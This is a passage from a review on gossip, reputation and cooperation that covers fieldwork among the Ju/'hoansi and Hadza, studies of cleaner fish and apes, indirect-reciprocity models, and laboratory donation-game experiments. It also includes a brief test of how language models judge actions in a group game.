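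Criticism came up in 171 of the 308 conversations (56%) and praise in only 22. Only one person was praised for generosity. The Ju/'hoansi insist on equality, and praising someone for sharing would imply that the others owed him something. The table shows what followed the criticism.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target heard the criticism but showed no response | 66 | 39% |
| Group opinion rallied against the target | 44 | 26% |
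| Target made amends or considered it | 22 | 13% |
| Others told the critic to stop | 12 | 7% |
| Target defended himself or herself | 8 | 5% |
| Someone left for days, weeks or months | 7 | 4% |
| Others refused to share or interact | 5 | 3% |
| Violence | 5 | 3% |
| Ostracism | 2 | 1% |

Criticism led to one of the last four outcomes in 19 cases, or about one in nine. Outright refusal to deal with the target, including ostracism, accounted for only seven. Wiessner estimates that about a third of the criticisms with no visible response changed the target's behaviour. Together with the 22 cases of amends, this suggests that roughly a quarter of all criticism affected conduct.

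Singh and Garfield (2022) read Wiessner's evidence as showing that verbal sanctions had limited effect. In their own research among the Mentawai of Indonesia, they found that formal penalties did more to restore cooperation between the two parties than to enforce norms. Some Ju/'hoansi complaints seem to have had a similar purpose. The most common subject was neglect of relatives, and complaining of neglect showed that the speaker still cared about the relationship.

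When a group did act together, the result could be severe. The village of Xamsa turned against a family because of the wife's drinking and affairs and the children's behaviour. Villagers stopped sharing with the family, and asked Wiessner to stop too, until the family left. After the wife died a few years later, the village welcomed the husband and children back. In another case, a man believed guilty of incest went into exile in the nearby hills after extensive slander, although he was one of the best hunters in the area. By 1996 the community respected him again.

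These sanctions usually do the critics little harm. Of 124 cases of group punishment that Wiessner checked for such harm, 11 had bad consequences for the people who took part, such as tense relations or the loss of a camp member. Only about a third of group cases involved everyone present. Those who kept quiet were second-order free-riders, in public goods game terms, but Wiessner never saw anyone punish them. Their silence was useful because it left the offender with enough friends to stay in the camp, and a camp of 30 people can't easily spare a member.

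The offender was present or within earshot in 69% of cases, so most of this criticism was not gossip. In another 21%, close relatives were listening who would obviously pass it on. People discussed an offender entirely behind his back in only 10% of cases, usually to gather support for confronting him later. However, Wiessner recorded only larger gatherings. In the Dutch study, 74% of gossip passed between two people, so if the Ju/'hoansi gossip in the same way, she would have missed most of it.

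Free-riders also received less criticism than the policing argument implies. Stinginess, greed and laziness made up 14% of the matters people complained about. Only five complaints concerned low effort, although every camp had capable people who produced far less than others. Lazy people lost social regard, marriage opportunities and exchange partners.

Wiessner also noticed that men avoided complaining about meat and left it to the women. In private, the men said they would give the offender none of their next kill. This is similar to a donor in the donation game declining to give. It suggests that a bad reputation may hurt free-riders mainly because others quietly choose not to help or marry them, and a study of conversations will largely miss those choices.

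### How widely people punish on behalf of others

Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, compared ethnographers' descriptions of punishment in 60 mostly nonindustrial societies. They counted as punishment anything that made an offender worse off, including gossip, ridicule and exclusion. They found at least two confirmed descriptions of people punishing on behalf of someone else in about 94% of the societies, and of victims retaliating themselves in about 67%.

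Almost everywhere, then, people respond to offences against others, as indirect reciprocity requires. But the most common response was punishment on behalf of the community, a category that includes punishment by formal institutions as well as by neighbours. Such punishment was more frequent in societies with more specialised work and more political organisation. Some of these societies may rely on officials to do what gossip does elsewhere. The comparison also can't show how often any of these responses happen, because an ethnographer is more likely to record a public punishment than a hunter's decision to send a neighbour less meat.

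### What reputations are about

Models of cooperation usually give each person one reputation, for being helpful or not. In *The content and structure of reputation domains across human societies*, Garfield, Schacht and colleagues (2021) searched ethnographic texts on 153 cultures to see what people have reputations for. They sorted the results into six groups: cultural group unity, dominance, "neural capital" (roughly, knowledge and mental ability), sexuality, social and material success, and supernatural healing. Reputations for helping others and conforming to the culture were widespread, but so were reputations for status and neural capital.

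The traits associated with leadership vary even between societies that get their food in similar ways. The Tsimane of Bolivia and the Chabu of Ethiopia both combine foraging with gardening. Giardini and colleagues report that male leaders among the Tsimane had reputations for being trustworthy and physically dominant, but not consistently for being generous. Among the Chabu, learning and intelligence best predicted which men became leaders, and strength was unrelated to leadership.

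A reputation for competence can guide cooperation without exposing free-riders. Giardini and colleagues describe research on Dominica and Peru in which a reputation for economic competence affected cooperation in more situations than a reputation for helping others. A person who needs a good healer or a skilled worker has reason to ask around, even if nobody in the village cheats. Talk about absent people could therefore have been useful to early humans for reasons that have little to do with policing free-riders.

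Ethnographic texts are uneven evidence for all this, since ethnographers recorded what interested them and often paid more attention to men. When an ethnographer wrote that someone was known for generosity, readers also can't tell how many of his neighbours would have agreed.

### Do neighbours agree about one another?

Smith and Apicella (2020), in *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers Disagree on Perceptions of Moral Character*, tested this among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, about 300 of whom still live by foraging. In August and September 2016, researchers visited 12 camps and photographed the adults in each. They showed the photographs to one participant at a time and asked who shared the most food, then removed the chosen photograph and asked again until everyone had a rank. They did the same for honesty, hard work and having a good heart, the Hadza phrase for good character, and for hunting ability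 among the men. Two of the 94 participants said everyone in their camp was a liar and refused to rank anyone for honesty.

The usual measure of agreement among rankings is Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. In small camps it can be misleading, because *m* judges who rank people at random will still score 1/*m* on average. Smith (2019), in *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation*, a dissertation that includes the same study, therefore converts it into the average correlation between two judges:

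*r* = (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

For a camp of eight, Smith estimates a *W* of 0.16 for good heart, which gives a correlation of only 0.04. The correlations for other traits are 0.04 for honesty, 0.03 for generosity, 0.08 for hard work and 0.23 for hunting ability. Knowing one person's opinion about who is generous is therefore almost no help in predicting another camp member's. In American studies that Smith cites, by contrast, people generally agree about the moral character of someone they all know.

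Both hard work and generosity raised a person's rank for good heart, and Hadza judges broadly agreed on how much. They disagreed more about honesty, which some seemed to count against a person.

Smith suggests that the Hadza may have no stable differences in character for observers to notice. In earlier public goods games, a person's contribution one year did not predict their contribution in a later year, but the contributions of their current campmates did. Alternatively, people may be consistently generous to some campmates and stingy to others, so that each judge is right about their own treatment. Crude measurement is a less likely explanation, because the same method found moderate agreement about hunting, which people seldom see one another do.

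Smith concludes that reputation and partner choice do not maintain cooperation among the Hadza, and more broadly that they did not produce human cooperation. Other findings in the dissertation support the narrower conclusion about the Hadza. People who had contributed generously in one year were no more likely to live with other generous people later, and when Hadza ranked the people they would like to live with, good character made only a small difference. For men, hunting ability seemed to matter more.

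This argument has a gap, though, because the researchers asked each person for their own evaluation, which is an image in Conte and Paolucci's sense, not a reputation. Asking "who do people here say shares the most?" would have come closer to measuring reputation. Even so, the result is awkward for any theory in which gossip brings a group to a common view, since these people live close together and depend on one another for food. They may not stay together long enough to form one. Camps move every four to six weeks, and only about a fifth of a person's campmates in a given year were also their campmates the year before.

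Hunting reputations seem to spread between camps. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports that the Hadza change camps about six times a year and eagerly give their opinions of how well people in other camps forage. The claim about their opinions rests on one researcher's personal observation, but it fits the greater agreement that Smith and Apicella found about hunting.

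Smith explains that skill produces a clearer reputation than generosity because strong norms oblige everyone to share, so a newcomer gains more by living with a good hunter than with a kind one. Yet the Hadza are not especially eager to share. In an experimental game described in Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, they rarely divided resources equally when they could keep more, and many took everything. Smith notes that hunters sometimes bring meat into camp after dark and have asked to hide carcasses under a researcher's vehicle. On this evidence, a Hadza hunter's sharing may depend more on whether his neighbours can see the meat than on any concern for his general reputation.

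The findings on the Hadza do not generalise to all foragers. Smith cites research on the Martu of Australia, who prefer to hunt with people who share more, whatever their skill. Even a reputation that everyone in a community accepts may not spread beyond it. Wiessner found that news of criticism seldom left a Ju/'hoansi camp unless it involved sex, violence or a funny story about a drunk or a show-off.

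### Judging others without language

Some animals also react to how others behave towards third parties. Cleaner wrasses are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients. They prefer to eat the client's protective mucus, but this harms the client and counts as cheating. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006), Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter showed in aquarium experiments that clients spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperating than near one whose behaviour they had not seen. Cleaners also learned to feed more cooperatively when their treatment of one client affected their access to another.

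The results for great apes are less consistent. Russell, Call and Dunbar reported in 2008 that chimpanzees who had watched one person give food to a beggar and another refuse spent more time near the giver. But Krupenye and Hare reported in 2018 that bonobos tended to prefer characters who hindered others over those who helped, perhaps because they took hindering as a sign of dominance. Melis, Hare and Tomasello found in 2006 that chimpanzees can pick the better of two partners for a task that requires cooperation, but those chimpanzees had already worked with both partners, so they were relying on direct experience. All these apes lived in captivity or in sanctuaries, and in some of the tests they were judging humans, so the experiments can't show how much wild apes use such information about one another.

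These animals form only images. A client that arrives after the bite cannot learn about it from the fish that saw it. Dores Cruz and colleagues describe sharing such information through gossip as unique to humans.

Cleaner fish show that judging a potential partner by how it treats others requires neither language nor a large brain. Fish and humans almost certainly evolved this habit separately, so the fish are not direct evidence about human ancestry. But if the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could also judge partners this way, early speakers already had opinions of one another to pass on. Gossip does not always evolve where it would be useful, however. Client fish would benefit from hearing about dishonest cleaners, but they have never evolved a way to tell one another.

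### What follows for the three claims about humans

The evidence gives modest support to the claim that cooperation beyond kin and regular partners depends on reputation. People everywhere care what others are like, and the Dutch participants wanted to help those they heard good things about. But the Hadza share food within camps without agreeing on who is generous, so cooperation does not always need an agreed reputation for generosity. Moreover, the claim is about people who seldom meet, whereas Wiessner and Smith studied people who lived in the same camp, and Dores Cruz and colleagues measured changes of opinion only about people the participants saw often.

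The observations better support the claim that reputation in larger groups depends on language. In about three-quarters of the Dutch reports, the speaker knew first-hand what they were passing on, so listeners could learn about events they might not have seen. The animals that judge one another without language have to see the behaviour themselves. The support is still only moderate, because the small-scale communities in these studies were small enough for people to observe much of one another's behaviour directly.

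Very little of this evidence bears on the claim that reputation and language shaped each other's evolution. The people in these studies already had fully developed languages, so their conversations can show at most that gossip is useful now. None of the studies measured whether people who were better at gossiping, or at judging what they heard, left more descendants. Smith came closest by checking whether Hadza who were preferred as campmates had more living children, and found little evidence that they did. Smith also cites two other foraging peoples, the Agta and the BaYaka, among whom people with more social ties had greater reproductive success, but a person can have many social ties without being good at gossip.

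## Mathematical models of cooperation through reputation

A mathematical model can test whether reputation alone could keep a group cooperating. Field observations cannot settle this, because real neighbours are often also relatives and old friends, ties that a model can leave out. The modeller specifies what people know and how they treat one another, then calculates whether a free-rider does better than a cooperator. If so, free-riding should spread, either because free-riders have more children or because others copy whoever is doing well. The result holds only for groups that resemble the model, but it shows how much people would have to know, and what they would have to tell one another, for gossip to sustain cooperation.

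### How well known a free-rider has to be

Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model gives the simplest answer. People meet at random to play the donation game, and the same two never meet twice. In each round, everyone is donor once and recipient once. Donors help everyone except those they know to be free-riders, and *q* is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation.

Suppose nearly everyone follows this rule. A cooperator receives *b* and pays *c* in each round, so she earns *b* − *c*. A free-rider pays nothing. Donors recognise and refuse him with probability *q* and help him otherwise, so he earns *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Cooperators do better if

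*b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*)

which simplifies to

*q* > *c*/*b*

If *c* is 1 and *b* is 4, donors must know more than a quarter of the reputations they need. When *q* is 0.2, a free-rider earns 3.2 and a cooperator earns 3, so free-riding spreads. When *q* is 0.5, the free-rider earns 2 and the cooperator earns 3. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* points out that this condition is similar to Hamilton's rule for help among relatives, in which relatedness takes the place of *q*.

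In this model, language raises *q*. Suppose a woman has seen enough to judge 10% of the people she meets. If a friend who has independently observed 10% of them tells her what he knows, she can judge 19%. A second such friend brings her to 27%, just above the threshold. Without these reports she would stay at 10%, and cooperation would survive only if recipients gained more than ten times what helpers gave up. As a group grows, each member can watch a smaller share of the others and has to rely more on reports. This is good theoretical support for the claim that reputation in larger groups depends on language.

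The condition only determines whether a group that already cooperates can keep free-riders out. In a group of free-riders, a newcomer who helps strangers loses *c* whenever she fails to recognise a free-rider, and she gets nothing back, so free-riding is stable too. The model also assumes that whatever donors know is true.

### Refusing a free-rider without looking like one

Donors also need a way to decide who counts as a free-rider. Nowak and Sigmund used image scoring. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule as simply approving cooperation and disapproving defection. Suppose Dan never helps anyone, so Ann refuses to help him. Anyone who judges by image scoring now thinks worse of Ann, although she did what keeps free-riders out. If Carla hears that Ann refused Dan and then refuses to help Ann, Carla looks bad too.

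This flaw can give donors a reason to help free-riders. Ann saves *c* by refusing Dan, but she loses *b* if the next donor has heard about the refusal, so her expected loss is *qb*. She therefore expects to lose more than she saves if *q* > *c*/*b*, the same condition under which reputation was going to deter free-riding. With *q* at 0.5, she saves 1 and loses 2 on average. If donors act on this calculation and help everyone, Dan earns 4 a round while the people helping him earn 3. Under image scoring, then, refusing free-riders brings back the second-order free-rider problem that it seemed to avoid.

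In 1986, the economist Robert Sugden had already described a solution that theorists call standing. A refusal counts against a donor only if the recipient was in good standing, so Ann can refuse Dan and keep her good name. The table compares image scoring with three rules examined in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023). Each entry is the reputation the donor receives.

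| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Stern judging also gives a bad reputation to people who help free-riders. Under shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whatever she does, so Ann's reputation would again suffer if she refused Dan.

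In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for the best rules. They let a judgement depend on the donor's own reputation as well as on the action and the recipient's reputation. That makes eight situations to judge and 2⁸, or 256, possible assessment rules. Donors have 16 possible strategies for deciding when to help based on the two reputations, so there were 4,096 combinations of rule and strategy to check. Eight of them kept cooperation high despite occasional mistakes and kept free-riders from gaining an advantage.

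The "leading eight" rules agree on five of the eight judgements. Helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation, whatever the donor's own reputation was, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The other three judgements, which cover a good donor helping a bad recipient and a bad donor either helping or refusing one, can go either way, which gives eight rules. Simple standing and stern judging belong to the leading eight, while image scoring and shunning do not. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) have since worked out exactly which rules are stable when everyone shares the same reputations but people make mistakes, and their conditions reproduce the leading eight.

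An observer applying any of these eight rules has to know whom an action was directed at. Hearing only that Ann refused to help is not enough to judge her, because the rules would clear her if she had refused Dan, who never helps anyone. Gärdenfors, whose own theory traces sentences to tool use, also links Nowak and Sigmund's model to the ability to say who did what to whom. A group that could only cheer or boo each person could manage image scoring but would have trouble with standing.

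A witness whom listeners trust can avoid this by telling them "Ann is all right" without mentioning Dan. But a listener who hears only the verdict cannot notice that the witness was wrong about Dan. *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation* makes the related point that Bob, when deciding whether to trust John, learns more by asking Alice whether John cooperated with her than by asking whether she cooperated with John. Studies of gossip find that people do often talk about what others did.

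### When people judge for themselves

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public assessment, in which everyone holds the same opinion of each person. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority that updates a donor's reputation after every interaction. Under private assessment, people form their own opinions from what they happen to see and sometimes misread it.

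One mistake can then cause others. Suppose Ann wrongly believes that Ben is a free-rider and refuses to help him. Carla thinks well of Ben, so she considers the refusal unprovoked and turns against Ann. Eva shares Ann's opinion of Ben, so she approves of the refusal. Carla and Eva now disagree about Ann, and whether either of them helps Ann or refuses her when they next meet, some onlookers will think it unjustified.

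A short calculation shows how fast this can spread under stern judging. Let *r* be the share of all opinions that are good. If everyone acts on their own opinion, an observer approves of a donor exactly when the two of them agree about the recipient. Either both think he is good and the donor helps, or both think he is bad and the donor refuses. If people form their opinions independently, the chance of this is

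*r*² + (1 − *r*)²

and this becomes the share of good opinions in the next round. Starting from 99%, the share falls to 98%, 96%, 93%, 86%, 76%, 64%, 54% and then 50%, even if nobody makes another mistake. By then an opinion is worth no more than the toss of a coin.

Kawakatsu and colleagues find the same end point in their fuller model, and free-riders then take over no matter how valuable help is. When a free-rider refuses to help someone, the half of observers who happen to think badly of that person approve of him. He therefore receives as much help as anyone else without giving any.

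Stern judging is an extreme case, but the problem affects most of the leading eight. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) shows that most of the eight are no longer stable once errors of perception are allowed. Even where one of them evolved, cooperation could drop considerably if errors were common. As a remedy, *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) proposes scoring reputations on a finer scale than good or bad, so that a single misunderstanding does less damage.

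These results suggest that if sharing in the Hadza camps depended on everyone helping only those they privately considered generous, disagreement as wide as Smith and Apicella found in the rankings would have destroyed it.

### How gossip can bring opinions together

In the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, everyone already has an opinion of everyone else, so gossip cannot raise *q*, but it helps by making people agree. After each round of private observation there are *T* rounds of gossip, in which each person adopts a random group member's opinion of, say, Ben. In a group of *N* people, this multiplies the chance that two of them disagree about Ben by about *e*^(−*T*/*N*). In another version, each person consults the same source with probability *Q*. Two people are certain to agree only if both consulted it, so this multiplies the chance that they disagree by 1 − *Q*².

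Setting the two factors equal shows how much of one kind of gossip has the same effect as a given amount of the other. The table applies the equations of Kawakatsu and colleagues to a group of 100 people who use stern judging, misjudge 2% of what they see and accidentally fail to give 2% of the help they intend to give. Help is worth four times as much to the recipient as what the helper gives up.

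| Rounds of random gossip | Chance of consulting one shared source, for the same effect | Share of opinions that are good | Can the group keep free-riders out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | No |
| 20 | 43% | 60% | Yes |
| 40 | 57% | 70% | Yes |
| 100 | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| Unlimited | 100% | 96% | Yes |

A group needs about 15 rounds of gossip to keep free-riders out, or about 34 if help is worth only twice its cost. In the first case, free-riders cannot spread after 20 rounds, but members still refuse to help one another about 40% of the time.

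Random gossip also produces agreement slowly. In a group of 100, twenty rounds involve 2,000 exchanges about Ben alone before anyone next observes him, whereas the shared source produces the same level of agreement with about 43 consultations. Random copying produces agreement only when two people's opinions happen to come from the same original opinion. The number of rounds needed also rises in proportion to group size, so 1,000 people would need 200 rounds to reach the level of agreement that 100 people reach in 20. Kawakatsu and colleagues note that in an infinitely large population no finite amount of such gossip would change the level of agreement.

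This complicates the claim that gossip allowed human groups to grow. Larger groups need reports more, but also find it harder to agree by chatting at random. People may get around this by listening mostly to a few well-informed neighbours, who act as shared sources. But when a shared source is wrong about Ben, many people make the same mistake about him.

### What a gossiper gains

The models so far assume that people pass on what they know, and don't answer Dessalles's question of what speakers gain by it. In *Explaining the evolution of gossip* (2024), Xinyue Pan and colleagues propose that people gossip because others treat gossipers well. They simulated agents that either gossiped or didn't and that each used one of six strategies towards partners, and let successful agents spread. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*,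 three of the six strategies tended to disappear: unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection and "reverse opportunism", which means cooperating only with agents that do not gossip.

The explanation is a feedback loop that *The Evolution of Gossip* (Pan, Nau and Gelfand, 2022) outlined earlier. Gossip makes reputations easier to learn, so agents begin to take them into account. Agents then benefit from protecting their own reputations, most obviously by cooperating with partners who are likely to gossip. Gossipers therefore receive more cooperation and become more common, which makes reputations even easier to learn.

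This answers Dessalles's question better than the earlier models do, because the gossiper needs no reward from her listeners. It also eases the second-order problem, since warning others now benefits the person who gives the warning. But the mechanism works only if people can tell who gossips, and it encourages opportunists to behave well in front of gossipers and cheat everyone else. A gossiper who reports only her own dealings with an opportunist will honestly recommend him to people he then cheats.

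### When the gossip is false

Accuracy matters as well. Stanford University (2024) reports that in this simulation cooperation thrived only when the gossip was accurate. Nowak and Sigmund's condition allows a rough estimate of how accurate it has to be. Suppose a fraction *e* of reports is wrong, with free-riders passing as cooperators and cooperators as free-riders equally often. A cooperator then receives help with probability 1 − *qe*, and a free-rider with probability 1 − *q*(1 − *e*). The difference is *q*(1 − 2*e*), so cooperation pays if

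*q*(1 − 2*e*) > *c*/*b*

If donors have heard about half the people they meet, and recipients gain four times what donors give up, the group can tolerate errors in up to a quarter of reports. If half the reports are wrong, gossip is useless no matter how much of it there is.

Lies are harder to deal with than random errors, because liars choose their targets. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* finds that strategic deception makes cooperation collapse, and cites a model by Suzuki and Kimura in which even a very small cost of building a reputation had the same effect. When reports become unreliable, people may stop listening to them. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two computational studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others.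 In both, players tended to ignore outside information.

Whether a speaker lies should depend on what she gains from the lie. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* approaches this through fitness interdependence, the extent to which one person's success depends on another's. In a single donation game, a listener who believes a bad report refuses to help, which saves her *c* and denies the target *b*, whether or not the report is true. A speaker who cares about the listener and not about the target would therefore gain as much from slander as from a fair warning. The assessment rule can change this. Under the standing rule, a listener who refuses to help a good person damages her own reputation, so a speaker who cares about the listener has a reason to tell the truth. A speaker who wants to hurt the target has no such reason, which is consistent with the conclusion in the title of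 *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*.

Kawakatsu and colleagues found an exception. In their model, less gossip is needed to stabilise cooperation when people tend to turn bad reports into good ones. Under stern judging, a strong tendency to turn good reports into bad ones can also help, because people who all hear bad reports agree with each other. Agreement can therefore matter more than accuracy in a group that uses stern judging. However, everyone in this model distorts reports in the same direction. People who flatter their friends and slander their rivals would create disagreement, and Kawakatsu and colleagues leave that case for future work. Giardini and colleagues also list the effect of dishonest gossip as an unsolved puzzle in the field.

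### Public reports among agents that plan ahead

In evolutionary models, people copy whatever has worked. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead model agents that each plan ahead to maximise their own total payoff. They look for equilibria, sets of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, and require this to hold after every possible sequence of events.

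The agents play the donation game in pairs that never meet again, and take turns as donor and recipient. The discount factor, *γ*, is the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. An agent with a *γ* of 0.9 values 10 units next round as much as 9 now. The results depend on whether the game has a known last round and on who learns what a donor did.

| Length of the game | Who learns what the donor did | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? |
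|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Anyone, even everyone | No |
| No last round | Only the donor and recipient | No |
| No last round | Everyone, by observation | Yes, if *γ* ≥ *c*/*b* |
| No last round | Everyone, from the recipient's public report | Yes, if *γ* ≥ *c*/*b* |

If players know which round is the last, cooperation fails in every round. A donor in the last round has no later round in which a good reputation could help her, so she refuses to help. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody has a reason to protect a reputation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

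Without a last round, a donor who always cooperates pays *c* now, receives *b* next round, pays *c* in the round after that, and so on. The present value of this sequence is

−*c* + *γb* − *γ*²*c* + *γ*³*b* − … = (*γb* − *c*)/(1 − *γ*²)

If she refuses and everyone then refuses her for good, she gets 0. Cooperating is at least as good if *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*, where *c*/*b* is a quarter if help is worth four times its cost. This condition is related to Nowak and Sigmund's. If each later donor hears of her refusals only with probability *q*, permanent cooperation is at least as good as permanent refusal when *γq* ≥ *c*/*b*. Agents can therefore fail to meet the condition either because they care too little about the future or because too few donors hear of refusals.

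The proof for public reports has the same flaw as image scoring. In Zhu and colleagues' model, recipients report only whether the donor helped, and donors refuse anyone who has ever been reported as a defector. Suppose a donor with a clean record meets someone already reported as a defector. If she refuses him, as the strategy requires, his truthful report marks her as a defector too, and she loses all future help. She would do better to help him, so the strategy is not an equilibrium in the strict sense the paper uses. A standing rule would fix this by having agents ignore a reported refusal if the recipient was already marked as a defector, which they can check because every report is public.

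Honesty is also fragile here, because a recipient's report has no effect on her own payoff. A small charge for posting a report would be enough to stop her from reporting, and a small bribe from the donor would be enough to make her lie.

Universal defection remains an equilibrium even when reports are honest and agents are patient. If everyone else ignores gossip and refuses to help, an agent does worse by helping. The mathematics therefore shows only that agents could cooperate, and Zhu and colleagues went on to test which outcome language-model agents reach.

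### Judging people in groups

In all these models, a donor faces one recipient and can refuse to help him alone, but a player in a public goods game can't withhold help from one member without withholding it from the whole group. What should a good person do when only one member of the group has a bad reputation?

Wei and colleagues extend Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search to this problem. In groups of three, each player decides whether to pay 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by *R* (between 1 and 3) and divided equally among the three. Everyone shares the same opinion of each person, as in the original leading eight. An observer judges each player by the player's action, reputation and number of good co-players. There are 12 situations to judge and 6 in which to act, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations of assessment rule and strategy.

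With error rates of 2% and *R* at 2, cooperation is stable in 656 of these combinations. The number falls to 250 when *R* is 1.5 and to 128 when it is 1.1, where a contribution barely benefits the group. These 128 combinations also achieve over 90% of the payoff of a fully cooperative group. They share a principle that Wei and colleagues summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players should contribute when both co-players are good, and a good player should contribute nothing when exactly one of them is bad.

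The payoffs show why this works even though it hurts an innocent player. With *R* at 2, three contributors earn 1 each. If one of them free-rides while the other two contribute, he earns 4/3 and they earn 1/3 each. If the two good players stop contributing, all three earn nothing, so each good player gives up 1/3 and the free-rider loses 4/3. When *R* is below 1.5, two players who contribute while the third free-rides have negative payoffs, so they do better by stopping.

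The principle is strict about one bad co-player but leaves open what to do about two, because free-riders are rare when they first appear in a cooperative population. A free-rider then almost always meets two good players, each of whom sees one bad co-player and one good one. If free-riding brings no advantage in those groups, it never becomes common enough for groups with two free-riders to matter.

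Wei and colleagues overstate their result when they call the principle necessary and sufficient for cooperation. They also found 528 other combinations that keep cooperation stable when *R* is 2. The principle is necessary only if cooperation must also stay close to its maximum despite errors and survive when contributing has little benefit. When *R* falls to 1.02, only 24 of the 128 remain.

In the two-player models, the share of good reputations settles at the same level wherever it starts, but with three players, 12 of the 128 combinations have a tipping point. If the share starts above it, cooperation recovers. If it starts below, almost everyone ends up with a bad reputation and stops contributing. This happens under rules that make it hard or impossible for people with bad reputations to redeem themselves, because they seldom meet the good co-players they would need to do so. The tipping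 point also requires observers to wrongly condemn people far more often than they wrongly approve of them. In the example that Wei and colleagues examine most closely, it appeared only when false condemnations were more than 20 times as common as false approvals. An occasional undeserved good reputation therefore helps a group recover, although it also shields some free-riders.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether language models judge by these rules. Between September and December 2025, they described the three-player game to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked, 50 times for each situation, whether a particular action was acceptable. They called the two actions X and Y to avoid loaded words such as "defect".

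Given only the basic facts, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in nearly every situation, much as image scoring would. The researchers then gave them either a summary of what the leading eight have in common or an explanation that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free-riding. Either addition made the models more likely to approve of withholding, mostly when both co-players were bad. When only one was bad, they approved of withholding in a minority of cases. In theory, free-riders could exploit a population that relied on these judgements.

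The result is a good reason not to assume that a language model will apply a stable assessment rule unprompted. It is weaker evidence that the models reason badly about cooperation. The basic prompt asked whether an action was acceptable, and many people would hesitate to approve of withholding money from an innocent player to punish someone else. Even the summary of the leading eight described only one-to-one encounters, and the most natural way to extend it to groups is to withhold when everyone else is bad. Wei and colleagues call that extension intuitive, and it took a search of 262,144 combinations to show that it was wrong. A designer who knows the better rule could write it into the system and use the language model only to report who did what to whom.

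## Laboratory experiments with people

The players in a mathematical model follow the rules the modeller gives them. In a laboratory experiment, real people play similar games for small sums of money, and researchers can add gossip to one game, leave it out of another and compare what people do. Field observers can't make this comparison by removing gossip from a village. Participants in the experiments below played on computers and knew one another only by letters or code names, so they could not retaliate afterwards.

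### Can gossip replace observation?

In everyday life, people who hear gossip have often also seen some of the behaviour it describes, so it is hard to tell which influenced them. *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment that separated the two, with 14 groups of nine students. Students played a donation game and wrote short comments about other players, which donors read before deciding whether to help. Writers were more positive about players who had helped more often, and donors gave more often to people with positive comments. The comments therefore gave useful information to people who had not seen the behaviour.

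Gossip also changed donors' decisions when they could see the recipient's record for themselves, even though it told them nothing new about what the recipient had done. The researchers concluded that gossip has a "strong manipulative potential". People may dislike going against their group's opinion. Or donors may have wanted help interpreting the record, since someone who helped three times out of six could count as generous or mean. Either way, a liar could turn people against someone even when they can see that person's true record.

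Donors responded more cautiously when they had only gossip than when they saw the record, helping cooperators less often and free-riders more often. This was reasonable, because some writers had seen only two of a player's six decisions.

Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, tested whether several comments work better than one. They had 132 biology students in Kiel and Vienna play in 11 groups of 12. A donor could pay €1.25 to give the recipient €2. After six rounds, students saw other players' full records and wrote comments of up to 50 characters about them. Each student then met the same recipient three times without knowing it, and saw either the record, one comment or three comments by different writers. The table shows how often donors helped, as estimated from straight lines the researchers fitted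 to the results.

| What donors saw | Help for someone who had never helped | Help for someone who had always helped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record | 29% | 80% | 51 points |
| One comment | 16% | 75% | 59 points |
| Three comments | 3% | 84% | 81 points |

The last column matters most because it measures how much a player gains from a good reputation. Under Nowak and Sigmund's condition, this difference must exceed *c*/*b*, which here is 1.25/2, or 62.5 percentage points. On these estimates, helping would pay only when donors read three comments.

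The estimates are rough because each line summarises only six averages. The figures for someone who had never helped are extrapolations, since the researchers left out the only two students who met such a person. The recipient's record explained 98% of the variation among the six averages when donors read three comments, 61% when they read one and 46% when they saw the record itself. Individual decisions would have been harder to predict than these percentages suggest.

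Three comments probably work better than one because misunderstandings partly cancel out. Writers and readers later rated how positive each comment was. The writer's rating explained 20% of the variation in readers' ratings of single comments, but 39% when the researchers averaged the ratings across three comments.

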